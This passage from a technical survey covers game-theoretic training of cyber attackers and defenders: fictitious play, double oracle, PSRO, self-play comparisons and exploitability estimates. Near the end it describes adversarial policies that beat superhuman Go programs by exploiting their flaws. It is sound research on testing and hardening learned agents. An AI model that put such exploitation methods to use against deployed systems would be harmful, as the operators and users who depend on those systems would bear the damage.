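KEEP's score fell to −894.1. The attacker disrupted the operational server in 63% of steps, which at 10 points each accounts for about 630 of the points lost. The stealthier exploit did more damage than the flooding, with KEEP scoring −757.5 when only the exploit was added and −392.4 when only flooding was. The old scripts, B-line and Meander, don't use either action, so KEEP still scored −14.9 and −16.8 against them, and testing with them would not have revealed the weakness.

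Potteiger and colleagues then trained KEEP further against a mixture of the new attacker, B-line and Meander. KEEP's score against the new attacker rose to −39.7, and the attacker no longer disrupted the server. The scores against the scripts fell slightly, to −21.2 and −18.8. The extra actions were the same before and after retraining, so these results are comparable with each other, but not with those of Ramamurthy and Dhir or McFadden and colleagues, who left the attacker's abilities unchanged. Potteiger and colleagues did not retrain the attacker after KEEP had adapted, so −39.7 is again a score against a fixed opponent.

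## Training attackers and defenders against each other

Retraining KEEP against a new attacker repaired its defence, but the attacker could then have trained again, and KEEP could have retrained in response. When both sides learn, this exchange continues, ideally until neither can improve. Simple versions of this training may never converge, even in the guarding game with two hosts.

### An opponent that keeps learning

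The defender's one-player transition function T_fixed depends on the attacker's policy, so if the attacker is also learning, T_fixed changes each time the attacker updates its policy. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*.

In the guarding game, let p be the probability that the defender guards A and q the probability that the attacker picks A. The attacker's expected gain, which is also the defender's loss, is

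2q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = 2q + p − 3pq

Raising p reduces this loss at a rate of 3q − 1. Against an attacker with q = 0.5, the rate is 0.5, so the defender should guard A more often. If the attacker has moved to q = 0.2 by the time the defender adjusts, the rate is −0.4, and guarding A more often increases the loss.

PPO's safeguards don't solve this problem. The clip discourages large changes to the learner's own policy, but the opponent's policy can still change. The value function predicts rewards against the attacker from earlier batches, so it can mislead the learner even if its predictions were once perfect. Deep Q-learning has the added problem of reusing old play, some of it against attackers that have since changed.

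### Learning in circles

Suppose the players take turns, and each switches to a best response to the other's current choice:

1. The defender guards A, so the attacker switches to B and gains 1.
2. The defender switches to guarding B, and the attacker gains nothing.
3. The attacker switches to A and gains 2.
4. The defender switches back to guarding A, the attacker gains nothing, and the cycle starts again.

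Every switch is a best response when the player makes it, yet the attacker gains 0.75 on average, more than the 2/3 it would get at equilibrium. Averaging the defender's choices over the cycle gives the half-and-half defender, whose exploitability is 1/3, so the average isn't an equilibrium strategy either.

Smaller steps don't help. Let x be the distance of p from 2/3 and y the distance of q from 1/3, both with their signs. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with step size η, the new distances are

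new x = x + 3ηy

new y = y − 3ηx

Squaring and adding these gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + 9η²)(x² + y²)

The pair of policies therefore moves away from the equilibrium at every step. With η = 0.1 the distance grows by about 4% per step, so it is five times as large after 38 steps. A smaller η slows the growth but never reverses it. If the players take turns updating instead, small steps make the policies circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

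The same algebra, with a different number in place of 3, applies to every zero-sum game in which each player has two choices and must randomise at equilibrium. It shows that correct gradients and small steps are not enough to guarantee convergence. It doesn't prove that PPO diverges in a network game, because PPO adjusts the parameters of a neural network rather than the probabilities themselves.

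### Responding to the past average

*Fictitious play* makes each player respond to the opponent's average behaviour so far instead of its latest choice. In the guarding game, the defender guards A if the attacker has picked A in more than a third of past rounds. The attacker picks A if the defender has guarded it in less than two thirds of them. Suppose both start with A and repeat their last choice whenever the two options are equally good. Their averages then develop as follows:

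| Rounds played | Share of guarding A | Share of attacking A | Defender's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.200 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.370 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 0.704 | 0.335 | 0.704 |
| Equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The choices still cycle, but each phase of the cycle lasts longer and the averages swing less. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach an equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a general-sum game with three choices per player in which the averages never settle. Network defence tends to be general-sum because of downtime, so Robinson's proof often does not cover it.

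Only the average of the policies converges. In the guarding game, for example, the latest best response always guards a single host. To play the average policy, a program can keep the old policies and pick one at random at the start of each episode, because averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour.

### Fictitious play in a network simulator

In *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, McDonald (2023) trained an attacker and a defender with PPO and a form of fictitious play in CybORG, on a network of five machines with episodes of 12 steps. The game is zero-sum, with the attacker trying to raise the score and the defender trying to keep it low.

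The cycle from the guarding game reappeared there. Once the attacker has exploited the most valuable server, it can escalate its access or exploit the server again, while the defender can restore the server or wait. If the attacker always escalates, the defender learns to restore at once, and the escalation fails because the defender's move takes effect first. If the defender always restores, the attacker learns to exploit the server again in the same step, so it keeps its foothold and forces another restore. Later policies mixed their two options.

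McDonald trained each side in its own run of 100 generations. In each generation, a new policy learned to score well on average against the pool of past opponents. A new opponent then learned to beat that policy and joined the pool. Training against a weak opponent produced a poor defender in the first generation. It faced an untrained attacker and learned never to restore anything. The next attacker scored 56.20 against it, compared with a little over 5 for attackers facing the best later defenders.

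One generation took about half an hour on a single machine, so 100 generations took roughly two days. Even the quickest defender policy needed about 113,000 games. The learner samples past opponents equally, so each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the next learner's games, falling from about 10% at generation 10 to 2% at generation 50.

To test the results, McDonald took the best policy for each side and trained fresh opponents against it. These are the average scores over 1,000 games:

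| | Pool-trained attacker | Attacker trained only against the pool-trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Pool-trained defender | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Defender trained only against the pool-trained attacker | 4.02 | 4.98 |

The table supports a weaker claim than McDonald's conclusion that the pool-trained policies accurately approximate optimal play. At an equilibrium, neither a fresh attacker nor a fresh defender could improve on the score of 4.79, but the attacker gained 0.59 and the defender 0.77, together more than a quarter of that score. McDonald's measure does not show this gap because it sets the exploitability of the best policy in each pool to zero and rates the others against it.

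Choosing a single policy may be part of the reason, since the convergence theorem applies to the average. A best response to a fixed pool doesn't need to randomise. PPO may still learn to randomise between two actions that do about equally well against the pool, but nothing ensures that it learns the right probabilities.

### Growing two sets of policies

The *double oracle* method, introduced by McMahan, Gordon and Blum in 2003, gives each player a small set of policies and calculates an equilibrium exactly for those sets. It then asks an "oracle", a procedure that finds best responses in the full game, for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture. Any response that improves on the current equilibrium joins the sets. In the guarding game, starting with one policy each, this takes three rounds:

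| Round | Defender's set | Attacker's set | Equilibrium between the sets | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guard A | attack A | guard A, attack A | attack B |
| 2 | guard A | attack A, attack B | guard A, attack B | guard B |
| 3 | guard A, guard B | attack A, attack B | guard A with probability 2/3, attack A with probability 1/3 | none |

In the third round every choice gives 2/3, so neither player can improve and the double oracle method stops. Fictitious play was still 0.037 away from the defender's best guarantee after 1,000 rounds. The double oracle reaches that guarantee quickly because it keeps the earlier choices but recalculates how often to use each one.

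The method must end because every round before the last adds a new policy, and the full game has finitely many policies that never randomise. When it ends, neither player can do better by switching from their mixture to any policy in the full game, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for general-sum games, although they can have several equilibria and the method may end at any of them.

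The guarantee puts little limit on how long the method takes. In the worst case, the sets may have to include nearly every policy, which is infeasible even for the ten-step toy problem. The method is practical only if a few policies can represent the important choices.

### When a learned policy stands in for the best response

Finding an exact best response in a network game is too hard, so the *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) algorithm, introduced by Lanctot and others in 2017, approximates one with reinforcement learning. A learner such as PPO trains against the opponent's current mixture, facing a policy newly drawn from it in each episode. The mixture stays fixed throughout training, so each run is the one-player problem that PPO was designed for. The algorithm then estimates the new policy's payoffs by running the simulator, adds them to the table and solves for the next equilibrium.

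If every learned response comes within ε of the best possible one, a weaker form of the guarantee still holds. The method stops when the learned responses no longer improve on the mixture, and a perfect response could then improve on it by at most ε. But PPO doesn't provide a value for ε, since it can stop at a local optimum without its scores showing it.

In round 2 of the guarding game, the attacker always picks B, so the defender's best response is to guard B. If the learner fails to find this response and returns "guard A" again, neither set grows, and the method stops with a measured exploitability of zero, even though the defender loses 1 in every game, 1/3 more than it would at equilibrium. Because a failed search gives the same measurement as a successful one, exploitability measured with learned opponents is at best a lower limit on the true value.

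Fictitious play with PPO loses its guarantee because Robinson's theorem also assumes exact best responses. Errors in the payoff table can add to the problem by giving the wrong policies weight in the mixture.

### From early experiments to combined defenders

Two papers from 2019 combined the double oracle with reinforcement learning for security. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* studies the order in which a defender should investigate alerts. It trains attack and defence policies with neural networks, finds the equilibrium mixtures by linear programming, and stops when neither new policy improves on its own side's current mixture. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* studies a defender that keeps changing its system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It uses deep Q-learning to find the responses because searching through all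 policies would be infeasible. Q-learning does not learn to randomise, but it doesn't need to here because the equilibrium mixture randomises between the trained policies.

A UK defence research programme was interested in training attackers and defenders against each other as a way to reduce overfitting. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme's projects typically used at most five network layouts or adversaries, and that defenders overfitted to hard-coded attackers. One study in the programme recommended further work on approximate best responses to limit how far an opponent could exploit a defender. Another project trained populations of attackers and defenders together on 60 artificial networks and kept 20 more for testing. Defenders trained on more networks did better on the test networks.

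Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, sped up the training of responses in the double oracle with potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. They also allowed several response learners on the same side, so different designs for a cyber defender can compete within one game, and the equilibrium determines how much weight each resulting policy gets. Using several learners also offers some protection against a failed search, because one may find a response that another misses.

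Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, gives results for a multiple-response framework of this kind from BAE Systems. Its final defender is a weighted collection of policies, with the weights taken from the equilibrium. The framework measures exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current mixture to a newly trained response:

| Simulator | Attacker's learning method | Exploitability at the start | Exploitability at the end |
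|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Miles describes the CAGE-2 result as a 132% reduction, but true exploitability cannot be negative, because the attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain nothing. The −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already in the set. The defender had become harder for this learner to beat, but it is unknown whether a better-trained attacker would also have failed. There is reason to doubt that it would have, given how much a change of reward alone helped Potteiger and colleagues' attacker against the CAGE-2 winner.

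### CyGym and larger networks

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator built specifically for this kind of game. It treats the contest as general-sum and models downtime through *workloads*, pieces of computing work that have a value to the defender. If a machine cannot run its workload, another machine it has access to may take over. Otherwise the work fails and the defender loses its value. Taking a machine offline therefore does more harm when no other machine can do its work, whereas CAGE-2 applies the same penalty to every Restore.

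CyGym also models zero-day attacks, which use weaknesses the defender doesn't know about. Both players know how likely each possible exploit is, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. The defender therefore has to prepare for attackers with different sets of exploits.

Each player can act on many combinations of machines, so CyGym's version of the double oracle accepts learned policies that improve on the current mixture, even if they are not the best possible. Lanier and Vorobeychik applied it to a scenario based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The equilibrium policies tended to do better than simple hand-written rules, which is encouraging, though such rules are a weak baseline.

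Network size is a separate obstacle. As of 2024, trained defenders in the UK programme had successfully defended networks of up to about twenty machines. Real networks can have thousands, and a learner that considers actions on all of them becomes slow and needs a lot of memory.

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, present MetaDOAR, which limits the learner's actions to a shortlist of machines. A small neural network scores every machine's relevance, based on its connections, its visible status and the overall situation, and the highest-scoring machines make the shortlist. The shortlist grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so it is only five times as long for a network of 20,000 machines as for a network of 10. MetaDOAR also stores earlier value estimates and reuses them for parts of the network that haven't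 changed.

MetaDOAR earned higher payoffs than competing methods on large CyGym networks. With 20,000 machines, the other methods either ran out of memory or took orders of magnitude longer to choose an action. These results show that the double oracle's training step can run at a realistic size, but a higher payoff does not necessarily mean lower exploitability.

The shortlist can also leave out the most important machine. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if restricting the choice to the shortlist loses at most ε of value in each situation, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for a discount factor of 0.99. The proof assumes perfect value estimates and an observation history that reveals the true state, and it gives no estimate of ε. The scores are trained to predict the reward of the current step, so they may undervalue a machine where an action has a benefit only later.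 MetaDOAR also treats the game as zero-sum, so unlike CyGym's original model, it cannot represent downtime that harms the defender without helping the attacker.

By contrast, PoolFlip, a training environment from 2025, keeps the game small. It builds on FlipIt, in which an attacker tries to take over a resource unnoticed and the defender tries to keep or reclaim it. A version of PSRO trains PoolFlip's defenders against a population of attackers. As in Hammar and Stadler's stopping game, players mainly decide when to act, so PoolFlip is better suited to studying how defenders cope with unfamiliar timing than how they choose which machine to restore.

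### The cost of the payoff table

With n attacker policies and m defender policies, PSRO needs a table of n × m payoff estimates. Lanier and colleagues point out that solving the table takes milliseconds and training a response takes a single learning run, whereas estimating each entry takes many runs of the simulator. If both sets grow from 3 policies to 14, the table grows from 9 entries to 196.

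Faster simulators help, but they usually leave out detail. Lanier and colleagues instead run the simulator less often, which they can do because some payoffs hardly affect the equilibrium. In the guarding game, equilibrium play produces "guard A, attack B" with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and "guard B, attack A" with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A small error in the first payoff therefore changes the value of the game four times as much as an equal error in the second. If the equilibrium uses neither policy in a pair, a small error in their payoff against each other has no effect.

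Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, has a fixed budget of payoffs to simulate in each round and predicts the rest:

1. It describes each policy by a list of numbers, such as its average behaviour in a fixed set of test situations.
2. Several small neural networks learn to predict payoffs from these descriptions, using every payoff simulated so far. The more their predictions differ, the less certain the payoff is.
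3. The program fills in the table and solves it many times with random variations, which shows how much the equilibrium is likely to use each policy.
4. It usually simulates the entry with the highest product of attacker weight, defender weight and uncertainty, and occasionally picks one at random.

The random choices are necessary because two policies can behave alike in all the test situations but differently elsewhere. Without random choices, the program could keep predicting a low payoff for a dangerous attacker that behaves like a weak one in those situations.

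Lanier and colleagues tested the method first on artificial games with 21 policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Over twelve rounds, each with a budget of 5% of the table, the method used 256 simulated episodes, compared with 784 for filling in every entry. The final exploitability was:

| How the table was filled | Game with informative policy descriptions | Colonel Blotto (dividing soldiers between battlefields) |
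|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Best competing method on the same budget | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random entries, one flat value for the rest | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry simulated | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In the first game, the difference from the full table could be due to chance. In Blotto, the full table was clearly better, probably because the equilibrium there uses 12 policies on each side instead of 2 and so depends on many more entries. Predicting the missing payoffs accounted for 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and carefully choosing which payoffs to simulate accounted for the other 38%.

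The evidence from network defence is weaker. On CyGym, the method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one new entry, while random sampling had to simulate most of the available ones. But the table had only 36 entries, and 25 were known from the start. Choosing entries at random worked almost as well if the program still predicted the others. On Cyberwheel, another cyber simulator, all the methods that simulated new entries performed equally well. Simulating fewer entries should matter more for large tables, which these tests didn't include.

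### How far the error bound reaches

The older theorem limits each player's possible gain to twice the largest error in the table. This bound is of little use when a method deliberately leaves unimportant entries inaccurate. Lanier and colleagues prove a bound that weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium mixture uses the corresponding policy. In their tests on artificial games, it was four to six times tighter than the older one.

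A player deciding whether to switch policies needs to know only how each alternative does against the policies the opponent actually uses. If the equilibrium uses s defender policies out of m and t attacker policies out of n, the number of entries that matter is

m × t + n × s − s × t

If each player has 21 policies and uses 2 of them, 80 of the 441 entries involve at least one policy in use. If each player uses 12, the number rises to 360, and predicting the rest saves little. Once the program has simulated all the entries that involve a policy in use, errors in the predicted ones cannot affect the result.

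The simulated entries are still noisy, and reducing the noise takes many simulation runs. In an example with 30 policies per player, four runs per entry leave a margin of error of about half the payoff range. Reducing the margin to 5% takes about 512 runs per entry. If the equilibrium used 2 policies on each side, only 116 entries would matter, and simulating them that precisely would take about 59,000 runs, compared with about 460,000 for the full table.

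Like the older theorem, the bound applies only to policies already in the table. A good attack that the learner never found would not appear there, even if every entry were measured perfectly.

In a general-sum game, the bound limits how much an attacker could add to its own payoff by switching policies, but not how much the defender could lose. An attacker that gives up a little of its own payoff to cause more disruption could make the defender lose far more than the bound.

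## Whether plain self-play is enough

In plain self-play, the two current policies play each other and both update, without payoff tables, pools of old opponents or repeated best-response training. Those additions exist because two learners that adapt only to each other's current policy can cycle through strategies without settling. If plain self-play worked, training attackers and defenders together would take much less computation. For about a decade most researchers assumed that it failed in games with hidden information, but a large comparison in 2025 found that well-tuned PPO did at least as well as the specialised methods on five small games.

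### The older view

Rudolph and colleagues, who ran the comparison, trace the older view to the cycling also seen in the guarding game. When information is hidden, best responses tend to form cycles, and a learner that follows them can end up as exploitable as possible. Researchers therefore took methods with convergence proofs and replaced their exact calculations with neural networks, turning fictitious play into Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) and the double oracle into PSRO.

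Another family of methods comes from *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard way to solve poker games. The regret of an action is how much more it would have earned than the policy did. For example, a defender that guards each host half the time loses 1 on average when the attacker picks A. Guarding A would have lost nothing, so the regret for guarding A rises by 1. CFR adds up the regrets in each situation and chooses actions there in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its policies approaches an equilibrium.

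None of these methods combines easily with neural networks. Fictitious play and the double oracle need a complete training run for every best response and may need many rounds. Versions of CFR that learn from sampled play must correct for how likely each sample was, which makes their training signal very noisy. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that bad settings had hurt PPO's results in earlier comparisons.

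### Seven thousand training runs

To test this, they needed games large enough to call for neural networks but small enough to measure exploitability exactly. They chose the following five, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1:

| Game | Information states | First player's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two dice with five faces each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
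| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

An information state is one possible history of what a player has seen and done. In Liar's Dice, players see only their own dice and bid on how many of both players' dice show a particular face. The other games are Hex and tic-tac-toe, each played on nine cells with the opponent's pieces hidden. A player that picks an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary version of each game and loses its turn in the abrupt version.

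Once a policy is fixed, a program can find the exact best response to it by working backwards from the end of the game. At each information state, the program picks the action that does best against the fixed policy's known probabilities. The standard software ran out of memory on these games. Rudolph and colleagues used a representation about a thousand times smaller than the game tree, which cut the calculation to 30 to 90 seconds. An exploitability of 1 means a worst-case opponent wins every game, whichever side it plays.

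They compared seven algorithms, testing 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm and game with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five combinations from each set of 50 with ten new seeds, another 1,750 runs, because the top result among 50 is usually due partly to luck. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

| Algorithm | Family | Result |
|---|---|---|
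| PPO, PPG and MMD | policy gradient | lowest exploitability, roughly equal |
| R-NaD | policy gradient with a special form of regularisation | close in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | fictitious play | close in some games, usually worse |
| PSRO | double oracle | mostly far behind, occasional success in Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | regret minimisation | far behind in every game |

PPG is a close relative of PPO, and MMD is magnetic mirror descent, the method that prompted the study. PSRO did much worse. In Abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of 1, and only the best tenth reached 0.75 or below. MMD reached about 0.20, although that figure comes from a trained opponent, so the true value may be higher. Training each PSRO response for twenty times as long made the results worse, probably because fewer rounds then fitted into the 10 million steps.

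Fictitious play also did poorly without neural networks. When Rudolph and colleagues ran it with exact best responses, its exploitability after 512 rounds was still 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, while a modern version of CFR had reached about 0.001 or less.

The entropy bonus was very important for PPO and related algorithms. They did best on average with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Anyone who ran PPO with those defaults would probably have concluded that the older view was right.

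### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced magnetic mirror descent. In each update, the new policy is the π that maximises

average value of the actions under π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, old policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two policies differ and is zero if they are the same. The "magnet" ρ is a fixed policy that attracts the learner, usually the one that gives every action the same probability. A larger α strengthens this attraction, and a larger η allows bigger steps.

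PPO has a counterpart for each part of the formula. It raises the probability of actions with positive advantages, its entropy bonus favours randomness, and its clip limits the size of the update. If the magnet ρ gives n actions equal probability, KL(π, ρ) is log n − S, where S is the entropy of the policy π. Because log n is constant, subtracting α × KL has the same effect as adding an entropy bonus with coefficient α. Rudolph and colleagues argue from these parallels that PPO should work for the same reasons as magnetic mirror descent.

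The attraction to the magnet turns the outward spiral of the guarding game into an inward one, but it also moves the point where the players end up. They reach a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player maximises its expected reward plus α times its entropy. In the guarding game, with p the probability of guarding A and q the probability of attacking it, this gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = (3q − 1)/α

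log(q / (1 − q)) = (2 − 3p)/α

Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance to this equilibrium, measured by a KL divergence, shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update if η is no more than α/L². Here L is the largest payoff, which is 2 in the guarding game. Solving the two equations and using the largest permitted η gives:

| α | p | q | Defender's exploitability | Attacker's exploitability | Updates that guarantee halving the distance |
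|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.466 | 0.023 | 0.133 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.686 | 0.359 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 278 |
| 0.01 | 0.669 | 0.336 | 0.002 | 0.002 | about 28,000 |

A smaller α brings the players closer to the Nash equilibrium at p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, but the guarantee then requires many more updates, and there is no guarantee when α = 0.

### What is proved and what is only observed

The theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game and exact values for the actions. It covers games in which each player decides once, and longer games if the program describes a policy by its sequences of moves, as the linear programs for small games do. Reinforcement learning programs instead adjust the policy separately in each situation. Sokota and colleagues saw this version converge in small games but did not prove that it always does. Their evidence for neural networks is also experimental.

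*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites more recent proofs that policy gradients with suitable regularisation reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The time needed grows as a power of the number of states, so these proofs are of little practical help for a game with 10^39 states. There is still no general convergence theorem for PPO with neural networks.

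The link between PPO and magnetic mirror descent is therefore an argument by analogy. PPO's clip limits updates differently from a KL penalty. Rudolph and colleagues accept that this difference matters when a table of probabilities has to be very precise, but they doubt that it matters much for neural networks. Their version of magnetic mirror descent is their PPO program with one extra KL term, so the similar performance of the two isn't surprising.

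### How far the comparison reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and the ranking of the algorithms varied even among those. They tested one version of each rival method, although dozens of PSRO variants exist, and any of these might do better. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

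Some details of the setup also favour the policy-gradient methods. Their starting value for the entropy bonus came from earlier success in games of this kind, while most of NFSP's starting values came from an example for a small poker game. NFSP and PSRO learned their best responses with deep Q-learning, so the comparison doesn't show how PSRO would do with PPO, which security researchers often use for this step. Dark Hex is also a weak test of whether a method can learn to randomise, because its first player can always win without randomising.

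None of the five games models a computer network, though Rudolph and colleagues list network security and intrusion response among the areas that might benefit. The board games have at most about 30 billion states and end soon after the nine cells start to fill. Both players have the same kinds of moves, so one neural network could play both sides, whereas an attacker and a defender would need one each. Most importantly, all five games are zero-sum, so the results don't cover a defender that is penalised for downtime.

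Long attacks may be a particular problem for plain self-play. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that the benchmark games need little or no exploration to find rare rewards. It proposes starting some training games from positions other than the usual start, which helps regularised policy gradients in harder games but can bias the equilibrium they learn. Training an attacker from a half-finished intrusion might introduce the same bias, since the defender's beliefs depend on how the intrusion reached that point.

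Exploration can be hard even in a simple fighting game. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained players for 25 million steps in a game where one special attack requires holding a button for 15 steps and then releasing it in a particular direction. Random play does this about 0.001% of the time. The trained players almost never used the attack, apart from one version of PPO that learned it briefly and then stopped using it. A larger entropy bonus might make such a sequence even harder to learn, because it encourages random actions that interrupt the sequence.

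Policy gradients scale to much larger games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It also cites two earlier programs that used regularised policy gradients to reach top-level play in the board game Stratego. But winning matches is weaker evidence of robustness than low exploitability.

### Noise in the advantage estimates

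PPO may also need modifying for games in which good play is randomised. Fan and Farina show that generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO usually uses to judge actions, is noisier than necessary in such games.

Their example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. At equilibrium both choose at random, so every action has an advantage of zero. If the first player picks heads, a perfect value function predicts 0, but the second player's choice then makes the result 1 or −1. With λ = 1, GAE credits this whole result to heads, so its advantage estimate is always off by 1, and lowering λ to 0.95 only reduces the error to 0.95.

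In a one-player problem, this noise in the advantage estimates tends to fade as the policy settles on good actions. When a game's equilibrium requires random play, the noise never fades and keeps pushing the policy away from the right probabilities, even after training has found them.

Fan and Farina's alternative, *Q-boosting*, trains a neural network to predict the result of each action separately. If the second player picks tails, the program compares the result of −1 with the prediction for tails, which is also −1. The difference is zero, so the second player's luck makes the choice of heads neither more nor less likely. The prediction network receives the hidden state during training, but the policy does not. Q-boosting reduces the noise only if the predictions are accurate enough, because otherwise prediction errors replace it.

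PPO with this change had more than 15% lower exact exploitability than PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent in Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games. It needed about 5% more computation. The ordinary versions in this comparison did better than those in the 2025 study, so weak competitors don't explain the improvement. In two-player no-limit poker, the new method won an average of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program, though Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win.

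A network simulator could supply what Q-boosting needs, since it tracks the true state during training. The prediction network for CAGE-2 would have to cover 145 defender actions, compared with at most 35 per step in Fan and Farina's games. It is unknown whether the gain would carry over, because much of the noise in network defence comes from alarms and failed exploits rather than the players' own choices.

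### Measuring robustness by attack

Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for CAGE-2, so researchers estimate it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) freeze a policy, train an adversary against it and measure how much the adversary gains. Potteiger and colleagues used much the same method when they trained attackers against CARDIFF and KEEP.

In a zero-sum game, testing both sides measures their combined exploitability, the total gain over equilibrium, without requiring the value of the game, which nobody knows for a large network. Suppose a defender and an attacker in the guarding game each choose A half the time. The best attacker gains 1 against this defender, and the best defender loses 0.5 against this attacker, a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to 0.5, which equals the sum of the two exploitabilities, 1/3 and 1/6, because the game's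 value of 2/3 cancels out.

As in PSRO, the result is only a lower limit on the true exploitability, because a better-trained adversary might gain more.

Timbers and colleagues checked how much their adversaries missed in games where the true figure is known:

| Game | Frozen policy | Share of true exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | random | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | trained by policy gradient | 97% |
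| Leduc poker, a very small poker game | random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | trained by policy gradient | 93% |
| Two-player Texas hold'em | random | 99% |
| Two-player Texas hold'em | always calls | 69% |

These adversaries used tree search and knew the frozen policy's probabilities, advantages that a real attacker might not have. A simpler method based on poker rules found 99% of the weakness in the policy that always calls, but only 65% of it in the random policy. A policy's measured weakness therefore depends on the adversary used to test it.

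Ordinary matches can be even more misleading. In Leduc poker, one trained policy was slightly more exploitable than random play, yet a program very close to equilibrium won only 30% as much from it as a best response could have.

In the FootsiesGym experiments, one method beat both versions of PPO in direct matches but lost the most to adversaries trained against it. The only method it was statistically significantly more exploitable than was one that trains with a pool of past opponents. The pool method also won on average against all the others, and its exploitability was not significantly different from PPO's. McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods only roughly, so these results are weak evidence against plain self-play, but they are a reason not to dismiss opponent pools. None of the policies won often against the adversaries trained against it.

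Training only against a fixed opponent seems riskier than either approach. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO adversary won 99% of the time against a policy trained in single-player mode. Almost all the selected policies from two-player training were harder to exploit.

### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

Strong Go programs can be far from robust. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search, and then trained an adversary against it. The adversary learned to win no matter how much search the program used, although finding the weakness took longer when the program searched more.

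The program's opponent won through a quirk in the scoring. The program ended the game while captured stones were still on the board, because its neural network wrongly predicted a win. Human players would have removed those stones and counted the game as a win for the program, but most computer versions of Go do not. In a network simulator, an attacker could similarly learn to exploit a flaw in the rules that a real network doesn't have.

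The same approach worked much less well in chess. The adversary beat a version of the program from early in its training but not the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary never won a game against these and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program still lost to the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish, so its apparent robustness was partly due to the adversary's failure.

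Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, then attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which also uses tree search. Their adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings by luring it into serious mistakes, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

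Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. This is a warning for network defence, where nobody retrained the attacker after KEEP adapted to it. Network defence is also harder than Go in one respect, because some information is hidden from the defender, while both Go players see the whole board. In addition, most of the trained defenders for CAGE-2 use no search.

Ordinary tree search is not a sound remedy when information is hidden, because the best move depends on what each player believes about the other. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses a search based on CFR that takes these beliefs into account, and proves that this method approaches perfect play in two-player zero-sum games as computing power and the accuracy of its neural networks increase. The theorem doesn't establish how exploitable a particular trained program is. The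 search also needs a model of the game, so it loses the main convenience of model-free learning.

### How many attackers to try

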